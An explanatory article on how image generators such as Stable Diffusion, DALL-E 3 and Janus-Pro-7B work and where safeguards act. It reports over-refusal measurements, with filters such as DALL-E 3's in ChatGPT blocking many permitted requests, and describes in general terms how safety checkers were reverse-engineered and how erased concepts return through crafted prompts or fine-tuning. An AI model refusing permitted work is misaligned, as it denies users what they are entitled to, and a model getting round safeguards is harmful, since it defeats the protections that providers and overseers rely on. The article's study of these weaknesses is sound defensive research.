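# Unified Multimodal Models and Image Generators: The Design and Safeguards of Janus-Pro-7B, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion

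## How text becomes an image, and where a safeguard can act

Text-to-image generators are AI models that produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Three well-known ones are Stable Diffusion from Stability AI, DALL-E 3 from OpenAI, and Janus-Pro-7B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion works this way, and so does DALL-E (OpenAI, 2025). Janus-Pro-7B is an autoregressive model, although lists of diffusion models often include it. It generates a picture the way a language model generates a sentence, one piece at a time, predicting each piece from those before it. Chen, Wu and colleagues, who built it, state in *Janus-Pro* (2025) that "the entire model adheres to an autoregressive framework", and *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal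 Models as Integrated Systems* (2026) also classifies it as autoregressive.

### Diffusion

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and to learn this it needs noisy images whose clean originals are known. Making them is easy. Take an image x_0, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and mix it with random noise ε, which a computer draws separately for every pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. How much noise goes in depends on a step number t. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, t runs from 1 to 1,000. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds noise of variance β_t, which rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because a single formula jumps straight to any of them:

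x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t. With the schedule above, the picture has a weight of about 0.95 at step 100 and the noise 0.32. By step 500 the weights are 0.28 and 0.96, and at step 1,000 the picture's weight is about 0.006, leaving almost pure noise. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.5 and a noise sample of −1 becomes 0.28 × 0.5 − 0.96 = −0.82 at step 500.

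The network then receives the noisy image x_t and the step number t, and has to predict ε, the noise that went in. Training consists of repeating this with random images, random steps and fresh noise, each time adjusting the network to reduce the squared error:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. Predicting the noise is as good as predicting the picture, since the mixing formula can run backwards. If the network correctly predicts −1 for the pixel above, then (−0.82 + 0.96) / 0.28 recovers the original 0.5.

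The loss derived from probability theory weights the steps unequally. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and got much better pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the Fréchet inception distance (a statistical distance between generated and real images, lower being better) fell from 13.51 to 3.17. They argue that the simpler loss helps because it puts less emphasis on nearly clean images, which are easy to denoise, so training focuses on the noisier ones.

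To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and works down. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the program removes a small fraction of it and adds a little fresh noise z:

x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

with α_t = 1 − β_t, and σ_t setting the amount of fresh noise. At step 500 the fraction is only about 1% of the predicted noise. The steps have to be small because the method treats each backward step as a simple normal distribution whose centre the network can supply, and that approximation holds only when each forward step added little noise. The last step adds no fresh noise, and its result is the picture.

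Two variations on diffusion are common. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Stable Diffusion greatly reduces the computation by running the whole procedure on latents, which are compressed numerical versions of images, instead of on pixels. Recent versions of Stable Diffusion also use rectified flow, a close relative of diffusion. It mixes picture and noise along a straight line, so the halfway point is half of each, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the picture.

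### Steering by the prompt

The denoising process described so far does not depend on the prompt. To add the prompt, a separate network called a text encoder turns it into a list of numbers, c, which the denoising network receives as a further input. In practice, this gives the prompt too little influence on the image. An earlier remedy used an image classifier to push each step towards the wanted content, but that required training an extra classifier on noisy images. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced a two-stage method that needs no such classifier.

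During training, the procedure blanks out the prompt at random some of the time, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. During sampling, the program asks for both predictions at every step and combines them:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t)

The number w is the guidance strength. Suppose that for one pixel the network predicts noise of 0.30 with the prompt and 0.20 without it. At w = 0 the result is 0.30. At w = 2 it is 3 × 0.30 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.50. The prompt changed the prediction by 0.10, and guidance tripled that change. Some works, including *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), write the same rule as the prediction without the prompt plus s times the difference between the two predictions, with s = 1 + w. Software settings for "guidance scale" often follow that form. Ho and Salimans found that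 raising w improves individual images but reduces the variety among them.

### The autoregressive route

A language model predicts the next word-piece, or token, from a fixed vocabulary. To produce images, it needs a vocabulary of image pieces. Janus-Pro-7B takes its image vocabulary from LlamaGen, a family of image generators introduced in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024).

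The vocabulary is a codebook of 16,384 entries, each a short list of numbers. An encoder network reduces the image to a grid with one cell for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, describes each cell by a list of numbers, and replaces that list with the nearest entry in the codebook. Janus-Pro uses images of 384 × 384 pixels, which become a grid of 24 × 24, or 576 image tokens. Each token takes 14 bits, enough to pick one entry out of 16,384, so the whole image takes about 1,000 bytes, compared with 442,368 for the uncompressed pixels. A decoder network turns the tokens back into pixels, with some loss of detail. Using more tokens reduces this loss. In tests by Sun and colleagues, going from 256 tokens per image to 576 cut the reconstruction error, again measured as a Fréchet distance, from 2.19 to 0.94.

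Once images are rows of tokens, generation is ordinary next-token prediction. Reading the grid row by row from the top left, the model assigns a probability to each of the 16,384 entries for the first position, draws one, appends it, and does the same for the second position with the first in view. The probability of a whole image is the product of these steps:

p(q_1, …, q_576 | c) = ∏ p(q_i | q_1, …, q_(i−1), c)

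where q_i is the i-th token and c the prompt. After the 576th token the decoder produces the picture. Classifier-free guidance carries over almost unchanged. The model computes its scores for the next token with and without the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference. One thing does not carry over: a diffusion model revises the entire picture at every step, whereas plain next-token prediction never goes back to a patch it has already written.

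The title *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* is a little too strong. LlamaGen outscored popular diffusion models at drawing an object from a named category at 256 × 256 pixels, but Sun and colleagues wrote in the same paper that their released models were still behind the best diffusion-based generators. The appeal of the autoregressive approach was that language models already work this way.

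### What makes a model unified

A unified model can both interpret and generate images. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design with encoders that turn text and images into a common numerical form, a backbone that processes them together, and decoders that produce text or images. In Janus-Pro-7B, the backbone is DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model, which handles both tasks with a separate image encoder for each.

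A chatbot can generate images without being a unified model. Before March 2025, ChatGPT's language model wrote a text prompt and sent it to DALL-E 3, a separate program that returned a picture. OpenAI then moved image generation into its GPT-4o model. The two arrangements look alike to the user, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the new generator as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture".

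Researchers disagree about which models count as unified. Some systems attach a diffusion model to a language model that can read images, and pass internal features between them instead of a written prompt. *Argus-Unified* (2026) calls one such design "loosely coupled" because the two halves keep separate token spaces, and does not count it as fully unified. *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* includes models that join a diffusion module to a language backbone without that reservation. What passes between the two parts matters for safety, because a text filter can check a written prompt on the way but can't interpret internal features, which are long lists of numbers.

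The designs also differ in whether the model itself can refuse a request. The denoising network of a diffusion model outputs only images, so it generates an image for any prompt it receives unless another part of the system intervenes. A model built on a language model can also output text, which allows it to refuse in words, though its developers may not have trained it to do so.

### Six points where a safeguard can act

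Suppose a user asks for a realistic photograph of police arresting a named politician, an arrest that never happened. A safeguard can prevent the picture or limit its harm at six points. ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026 (Willison, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 8 September 2026), has safeguards at most of them.

**Training data.** Developers can act earliest, long before any request, by removing material from the training set so that the model never learns to draw it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company filters out some personal information and uses classifiers to reduce explicit content, including sexual content involving minors. Such filtering does little against the fake arrest, because a model can combine harmless news photographs of politicians with harmless photographs of arrests.

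**Model weights.** Developers can change the trained model through safety alignment, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, or through methods that make an image generator forget a concept. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *OVERT*, a study of how image generators refuse requests, that such methods usually fix isolated problems because training data are scarce and retraining is expensive.

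**The prompt.** A prompt filter checks the request before generation starts. Simple filters search for forbidden words. OpenAI uses a language model to assess whether the request breaks its policy, which could allow the filter to detect that the politician is a real person and that the arrest never happened. Any photographs the user uploads are also checked.

An output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI uses a model that reasons about images and text together. The add-on checker for Stable Diffusion is much cruder. It measures how similar the image is to a list of unsafe concepts, most of them sexual, so it would probably let through a fake image of an arrest.

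**The provenance mark.** The image can carry evidence of its origin, either as signed metadata in the industry format C2PA or as an invisible watermark such as Google DeepMind's SynthID. ChatGPT Images 2.5 adds both. A mark helps a newspaper or social network that checks for it find out later that the arrest is fake, but it does not stop anyone from making the picture.

**Control of access** determines who may use the model. A service can suspend an account, which OpenAI mentions doing in some cases of repeated biological misuse. A developer can also decline to publish the weights, or publish them under a licence that forbids certain uses.

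Who controls these points depends on where the model runs.

| Point | Public weights | Hosted service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | The developer until release; afterwards anyone who trains the model further | The provider |
| Model weights | The developer until release; afterwards anyone with a copy | The provider |
| Prompt | Whoever runs the copy | The provider |
| Finished image | Whoever runs the copy | The provider |
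| Provenance mark | Whoever runs the copy | The provider adds it; platforms and viewers decide whether to check |
| Control of access | The developer, once, in choosing to publish and on what licence | The provider, for as long as the service runs |

The columns describe ways of running a model, not types of model. A company that hosts Stable Diffusion on its own servers can filter prompts and close accounts, as OpenAI can. Neither that company nor Stability AI can control the copies on other people's computers.

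### Two error rates

A safeguard can fail by letting harmful content through or by blocking something harmless. The unsafe-output rate is the share of test requests that yield an image or text judged harmful; many papers call it the attack success rate. Over-refusal means declining a request that the provider's policy permits.

Suppose three generators each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 permitted ones. Generator A has an unsafe-output rate of 0% because it refuses every request, which also makes it useless. Generator B refuses nothing, so its over-refusal rate is 0%, but 90 of the harmful requests produce harmful images. Generator C produces 8 harmful images and refuses 12 permitted requests. Its unsafe-output rate is higher than A's and its over-refusal rate is higher than B's, but it is the only one of the three that a sensible company would offer to the public.

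Cheng and colleagues measured both errors on real systems. They wrote 1,800 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 harmful counterparts. One of the harmless prompts was for a tutorial on blowing up buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. Three AI models that can read images voted on whether each resulting picture was harmful. The unsafe-output rates below are 100% minus the share of safe responses in their results.

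| System | Unsafe-output rate | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 17.5% | 51.7% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface | 32.6% | 18.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 37.8% | 35.9% |
| Imagen-3 (Google) | 42.5% | 29.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with the add-on checker | 80.5% | 2.0% |

DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT produced by far the fewest unsafe images, and Stable Diffusion refused by far the fewest harmless requests. DALL-E 3 through the programming interface did better than FLUX1.1-Pro and Imagen-3 on both counts. Choosing between the two versions of DALL-E 3 is harder because the ChatGPT version let through 15 percentage points fewer harmful images but refused 33 points more of the harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues suspect that both versions use the same filters, with stricter settings in ChatGPT. Overall, safer systems tended to refuse more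 harmless requests (a rank correlation of 0.898).

On prompts about illegal activities, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless ones and only 67% of the harmful ones, so strictness alone does not explain its refusals. The filter is reacting to the wrong features of a request, and making it stricter or laxer would not fix that.

The harmless prompts are deliberately difficult. For each one, the researchers sampled eight answers from Chameleon-7B, an earlier unified model, and kept the prompt only if Chameleon refused often enough. The results therefore don't mean that ChatGPT refused half of all ordinary requests. The study also held every company to one standard, which treats educational use of copyrighted material as harmless, so some of the refusals it counts as errors may be a provider correctly applying its own stricter policy. A weak model can also get a low unsafe-output rate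 by failing to draw what was requested. The checker on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large blocked only 3.0% of the harmful requests, but 19.5% of the responses counted as safe because many of the pictures did not show anything harmful.

Companies do not always publish both rates. OpenAI reports that 1.09% of a set of deliberately challenging prompts led the stronger of its two ChatGPT Images 2.5 models to show an unsafe image. It gives no figure for over-refusal, so the 1.09% could come from accurate filters or from filters that also block many harmless requests. The 1.09% is also not directly comparable with the 17.5% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, because the prompts and judges were different.

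## Stable Diffusion: an open model whose safeguards its users control

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models that Stability AI and several research partners first released in 2022. Anyone can download the weights and run them on a home computer. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues published the underlying design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

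### Latent diffusion

Running diffusion directly on pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues estimated that training the most powerful models of the time took 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and that generating 50,000 pictures took about five days. Most of the bits in a digital image describe variations too fine to notice, but a network that works on pixels has to process all of them. Latent diffusion leaves the fine detail to a separate compression network, called an autoencoder, and runs the denoising on the compressed image.

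The autoencoder has two halves. An encoder turns the picture into latents, and a decoder turns latents back into a picture. In version 1 of Stable Diffusion, according to *Generative Models* (2026), the encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and describes each remaining cell by four numbers. For a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, that gives

512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values

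64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 latent values

which is a reduction by a factor of 48. The latents are ordinary decimal numbers, unlike the image tokens of Janus-Pro.

Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoder using a measure of perceptual similarity and a second network trained to distinguish patches of its output from patches of real photographs. They did this because minimising the error pixel by pixel tends to give blurry pictures. The autoencoder needs training only once, and developers can then build many different generators on top of it.

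The denoising network learns just as it would on pixels, except that it receives noisy latents z_t and the encoded prompt τ(y):

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

The denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks its input through several layers and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. A text encoder encodes the prompt. Version 1 uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with their captions.

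The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention, a calculation that lets each position in the picture draw on the words most relevant to it:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Each position produces a query, a list of d numbers that forms one row of Q. Each word of the prompt produces a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). Multiplying a query by a key and dividing by √d gives a score for how relevant that word is to that position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives the weighted average of the values. If the prompt contained only the words "fox" and "snow", and their scores for one position were 2 and 0, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, and that patch of the picture would take most of its content from "fox".

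### Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5

The original design uses the encoded prompt to guide the picture, but the encoded prompt never changes. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) found this one-way arrangement too limiting and replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer cuts the latents into 2 × 2 patches and puts them in one sequence with the words of the prompt. A picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels gives 4,096 patches. In each attention step, every word and patch can be updated using all the others, so the representation of the prompt changes as the picture takes shape. Outside that shared step, text and image have separate weights because the two kinds of data are different. In a controlled comparison, this design performed better than both a transformer with cross-attention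 and one that used the same weights for everything.

Esser and colleagues also compressed images less, using 16 numbers per latent cell instead of 4, which lowered the compression factor from 48 to 12. The decoder limits how sharp a generated image can be, and with this change its reconstruction error, measured as a Fréchet distance, fell from 2.41 to 1.06.

The training objective changed too, to rectified flow. With t running from 0 (the picture) to 1 (pure noise), its straight-line mixture is

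z_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

The direction from the picture to the noise is ε − x_0 at every point on this line. The network v_θ learns to predict it by minimising

‖v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0)‖²

If a latent value is 0.5 and the noise sample is −1, the mixture halfway between them is −0.25, and the direction from the latent value to the noise is −1.5. The program recovers the latent value by subtracting the remaining distance times the direction: −0.25 − 0.5 × (−1.5) = 0.5.

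The program needs several steps because the network has only the mixture to work from. Many different pictures could have produced that mixture, so the network predicts an average direction, which the program corrects over the following steps. With perfect predictions, one step would be enough. Larger models need fewer steps. When Esser and colleagues cut the number of steps from 50 to 5, the match between picture and prompt fell by 4.3% in a small model and 2.7% in their largest.

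Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulas under 24 conditions. Plain rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67, well behind the formula from the original latent diffusion work at 2.88. Rectified flow ranked first, with an average of 1.54, only when training concentrated on the middle of the line between image and noise, because the network has little to learn at the ends, where the best prediction is close to a simple average.

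Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* says that the first public model of this generation, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, "didn't fully meet our standards". Version 3.5 followed in October 2024. Its Large model has 8.1 billion parameters and its Medium model has 2.5 billion. A Turbo variant of Large makes a picture in four steps. Medium needs 9.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, not counting the text encoders, which a gaming computer can provide. The company designed the models to be easy to fine-tune, or train further on a user's own pictures. They are free for research and for businesses with less than $1 million in annual revenue.

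Two years later, Stable Diffusion 3.5 still has no successor. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5* page describes Large as the most powerful model in the family, and the company's licence, as recorded on 29 August 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Model License* (2026), still covers the 3.5 models. Stability AI now puts audio tools at the top of its home page, and the investors in its August 2026 funding round included Sony Music and the games company Electronic Arts. Other companies have built on the design. Qwen-Image, an open-weights generator that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2025, uses the same type of transformer with 20 billion parameters, as Willison noted at the time.

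### Filtering the training data

Version 1 learned from LAION-5B, a public list of more than 5 billion links to captioned images on the web. LAION, the non-profit organisation that compiled it, labelled images that looked inappropriate but left them in, partly so that researchers could study them. The developers of Stable Diffusion kept them too. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, searched the dataset for the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found that 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. When they gave Stable Diffusion the same phrase as a prompt, more than 75% of its pictures showed nudity, against an average of 35%. The model had learned a sexual stereotype from the web and applied it to a prompt that did not ask for nudity.

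In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B also contained more than 3,000 entries suspected of linking to images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed over 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset offline, but Stable Diffusion had by then been public for more than a year, and withdrawing a dataset does not change models already trained on it.

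For version 2, in November 2022, the developers removed explicit images from the training data and trained a new model, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested versions 1.4 and 2 on 4,703 prompts likely to lead to inappropriate pictures, using an automatic detector to count images with exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 and version 2 produced 417, so filtering had removed about half the nudity. Users complained that the pictures had got worse, and the developers filtered less aggressively for version 2.1.

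In a collection of billions of images, some explicit ones probably slip past any classifier. Schramowski and colleagues also point out that the developers filtered the image generator's training data but used a text encoder that someone else had trained on unfiltered data.

Esser and colleagues also filtered sexual content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI says that it avoids adult websites and filters its data with classifiers. It also checked a subset of the data against lists of known child abuse images and found none, but this check could not detect images outside the subset or images that investigators had not yet catalogued. Even without abuse images in its training data, a model can combine what it learned separately from pictures of children and from adult sexual content. Stability AI's *Generative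 AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* therefore commits the company to keeping the two apart in its training sets.

### The safety checker

The original release came with an output filter called the safety checker. It uses CLIP, which can convert a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, an embedding, such that pictures and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. The developers chose a set of unsafe concepts, computed their embeddings in advance and stored the results. After each generation the checker computes the embedding u of the new picture and compares it with every stored concept c_i. It blocks the picture if, for any concept,

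cos(u, c_i) > τ_i

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, and τ_i is a threshold that the developers set by hand for that concept. With a threshold of 0.20, a picture that scores 0.22 is blocked and one that scores 0.18 gets through. The code of Bumblebee, a software library that includes a copy of the checker, lists 17 unsafe concepts and 3 "sensitive" ones. A match with a sensitive concept does not block a picture but makes the other thresholds slightly stricter.

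The developers published the embeddings without the words behind them. According to the version 1.4 model card, reproduced on DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* page, they hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it anyway in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it targets sexual content and ignores violence. The secrecy mostly hurt people who wanted to use the filter responsibly, because they could not tell what it would miss.

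The checker also makes mistakes in detecting the one kind of harm it looks for. In the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), Schramowski and colleagues called its false-positive rate too high for their measurements, though they thought it good enough for warning users. This is consistent with the few blocks that Cheng and colleagues recorded, because their harmful requests covered many other kinds of harm.

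Comparing embeddings can't account for context. A nude in a museum catalogue and a nude made to humiliate a former partner may have almost the same embedding, so a fixed threshold treats them alike.

### Safe Latent Diffusion and the I2P prompts

Schramowski and colleagues proposed intervening earlier, while the picture is forming. Their method, Safe Latent Diffusion, extends classifier-free guidance. To the predictions with and without the prompt it adds a third, for a fixed text S that lists unwanted content such as "hate, harassment, violence, suffering", and it steers away from that text:

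ε̄ = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

Here ε(z) is the prediction without text, ε(z, c) is the prediction with the user's prompt, and s is the guidance scale. The factor μ sets the strength of the correction separately for each value in the latent. It is 0 wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the prediction for the unsafe text by more than a small threshold, so that parts of the picture unrelated to the unsafe text stay unchanged.

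Suppose the network predicts noise of 0.20 for one value without text, 0.30 with the prompt and 0.40 with the unsafe text. At s = 3, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.50. With the full correction (μ = 1), γ is 0.20 and the result is 0.20 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.10. The prompt and the unsafe text both raised the prediction above 0.20, but the correction moved the guided result below it.

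Most settings leave the first few steps alone, because those steps determine the overall composition and the aim is to change as little as possible. Weak settings remove superficial blood, for instance. Stronger ones put a nude figure in a bikini, and still stronger ones put it in a dress.

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built a prompt set called I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which became a standard test. Gandikota and colleagues used it in their comparison of versions 1.4 and 2, and *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) still uses its seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. To build the set, Schramowski's team searched Lexica, a website of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 keywords and collected the prompts that real users had typed to make the top results. After the team removed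 duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained. Most look innocent, and a standard toxicity detector flagged only 1.5% of them, so a filter that searches prompts for offensive words would have missed nearly all.

The team generated ten pictures for every prompt and had two classifiers judge them.

| Setting | Inappropriate pictures |
| --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% |
| Unsafe text as an ordinary negative prompt | 18% |
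| Safe Latent Diffusion, weak | 29% |
| Medium | 19% |
| Strong | 13% |
| Maximum | 9% |

A negative prompt is text that the program steers away from throughout generation, with no threshold or delay. It performs about as well as the medium setting but changes the whole picture. Schramowski and colleagues think most of the remaining 9% are false alarms by a cautious classifier. The maximum setting reduced image quality only slightly. The Fréchet distance rose from 14.4 to 18.8, but in a user study about 64% of people rated those pictures as good as the originals or better.

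Safe Latent Diffusion works only if the model has learned to represent unsafe content, because otherwise it has no prediction to steer away from. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such material from the training data. Still, when they applied the method to version 2, which was trained on filtered data, the combination did better than either approach alone.

### Erasing a concept

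Safe Latent Diffusion protects only while it is running. Gandikota and colleagues wanted to build the same correction into the weights, so that a developer could publish the model without relying on users to keep a filter switched on. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion, needs no pictures, only the name of the concept c. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ*, and trains a second copy, with weights θ, to make this prediction whenever the prompt mentions c:

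ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η · [ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t)]

The term in brackets is how much the concept changes the frozen model's prediction. The target subtracts η times that difference from the prediction without text. If the frozen model predicts 0.20 without text and 0.30 for "nudity", the new model learns to predict 0.10 at η = 1 and −0.10 at η = 3. Training minimises the squared error against this target over 1,000 small updates, which takes a tiny fraction of the effort of retraining.

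The effect of the erasure depends on which weights the training changes. Changing only the cross-attention weights, where the prompt enters, makes the erasure depend on the prompt's wording. That suits an artist's style, which should disappear when a user names the artist, without affecting other styles. Nudity often appears even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so Gandikota and colleagues changed the other weights to erase it. When they changed those weights to erase Van Gogh's style, traces of it also vanished from pictures in the style of other painters.

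On the I2P prompts, erasure cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the retrained version 2. To test the erasure of artists' styles, the researchers asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a picture came from the same artist as five real works. The artist's own work scored 3.85, images from unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 3.21, and images made after erasure scored 1.12.

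Stronger erasure does more damage to the rest of the model. Gandikota and colleagues measured this damage by prompting the model for images of ten kinds of ordinary object and checking whether a classifier recognised the objects.

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 reduces nudity by another 9 percentage points and makes the harm to unrelated objects about five times as large.

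Erasing whole classes of object did even more damage. On average, the classifier's recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but its accuracy on the nine other classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but reduced accuracy on the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" mostly failed. The model stopped drawing crosses but still drew churches, and recognition fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%.

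*CRCE* (2025) attributes this to the training target, which contains the concept to erase and nothing about its neighbours. As a result, a model may lose concepts it should keep, or it may still draw things that belong to the erased concept. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that earlier tests missed both problems because they checked a single name. A model that has lost "vehicle" should also have lost "car" and "red car", so the paper's benchmark tests such cases, along with the effect on neighbouring concepts and the leakage of attributes onto unrelated objects. Newer methods still face this trade-off. In the tests of *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), Erased Stable Diffusion removed artists' styles thoroughly but significantly degraded the pictures, while two gentler methods preserved quality but sometimes failed to erase the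 styles. The paper's own method did well at both erasing styles and preserving quality, and it could remove up to 100 celebrities at once.

### How durable erasure is

Later evaluations contradict a 2023 claim by Gandikota and colleagues that their erasure method changes a model permanently, so that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". If the claim were true, erasure would solve the main problem of open models.

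Some of them test the erased model without modifying it, using prompts designed to bring the concept back. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a more robust method, reports that existing methods still do not reliably erase nudity under such prompts. Nudity is also the most important case. It is a broad concept that takes many visual forms and has no single name, whereas an artist's style is usually tied to the artist's name.

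Other studies test what happens when someone trains the erased model further. *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026) found that such fine-tuning can bring the erased concept back. It also observes that developers of erasure methods have concentrated on whether the concept disappears and other pictures stay good, and have paid little attention to whether the erasure lasts. This omission is especially serious for Stable Diffusion because people often fine-tune it, usually for innocent reasons such as teaching it a product or a drawing style.

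This fragility is not very surprising, because Erased Stable Diffusion changes the model's response to a concept with 1,000 small updates to a network that learned from billions of pictures. Failures such as the churches without crosses suggest that much of the underlying knowledge remains, and further training can change the response again.

Researchers have extended erasure to newer designs. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) adapts it to rectified-flow models, such as Stable Diffusion 3, and *Obliviate* (2026) to autoregressive ones, including Janus-Pro. In both kinds of model, stronger erasure tends to reduce quality, and in *Obliviate*'s tests the size of the reduction varied widely between models. Some recent methods, including the one in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, intervene during generation instead of changing the weights. These methods are quick to apply and work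 with several models, but anyone who has downloaded the original weights can run the model without the intervention, which is the weakness Gandikota and colleagues had set out to remove.

### What publishing the weights changes

Stability AI says its hosted service analyses both the prompt and the finished picture. According to its transparency report, human moderators review flagged requests, the company can close accounts, and every picture carries signed C2PA metadata. In the year the report covers, the company sent 13 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material.

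The safety checker and Safe Latent Diffusion are not part of the model's weights, so whoever runs a copy decides whether to use them. Even a commercial website may choose not to. Schramowski and colleagues found in 2022 that Lexica's own image generator, which used Stable Diffusion, showed pictures that the checker would have withheld. External filters on an open model protect people who want protection, such as a school or a company worried about embarrassing pictures, but they don't stop someone who wants harmful pictures.

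Safeguards inside the model are harder to remove, because doing so takes further training, suitable pictures and some skill. Data filtering should be the hardest to undo, since the model never learned the material well, but fine-tuning can teach a model what its developers left out, just as it can restore what they erased. Stability AI says that it fine-tunes its models for safety before release and that all of them passed stress tests of whether they could produce child abuse images, including tests of Stable Diffusion 3 with a British police unit. These tests cover the models only as released, and in its child-safety principles the company acknowledges that people have since built models specifically to produce abuse images, and that some have built public tools that undress people in photographs.

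In its principles, the company also promises provenance marks "by default in any image or video that our models output". Its transparency report says that it has not implemented them for its openly released models, and that other kinds of watermark it tried reduced picture quality. So for now, the company keeps this promise only on its hosted service.

The remaining safeguard is legal. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 31 July 2025, applies explicitly to people who run the weights themselves. It forbids sexually explicit content, impersonation without consent, disinformation and the deliberate bypassing of safeguards. The company can revoke the licence of anyone who breaks the policy. A business has good reason to comply, because it can be identified and has something to lose. The company is unlikely ever to notice an anonymous person running a copy on a home computer,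 and revoking the licence does not delete the copy. The policy is also stricter than the law in many countries, where explicit pictures of consenting or imaginary adults are legal, so it forbids many things that nobody will pursue.

### The case for open release

Stability AI (2023) told the US Congress that it publishes its models to promote access for all and to let developers adapt them to new uses. It argued the same year that open models also help competition and "promote safety through scrutiny". The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but good evidence supports the argument about scrutiny.

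Schramowski and colleagues could trace a sexual stereotype from the training data to the pictures because both the data and the model were public. Thiel could find the abuse images in LAION-5B for the same reason. Rando and colleagues showed that the safety checker did not check for violence, although its developers had hidden the list of concepts. Gandikota and colleagues needed the weights to develop erasure, and others needed them to show that it doesn't last. Outsiders can test a closed model too, as Cheng and colleagues did with DALL-E 3, but they see only prompts and results. When a closed model refuses a harmless request or draws a harmful picture, only the company can find out why.

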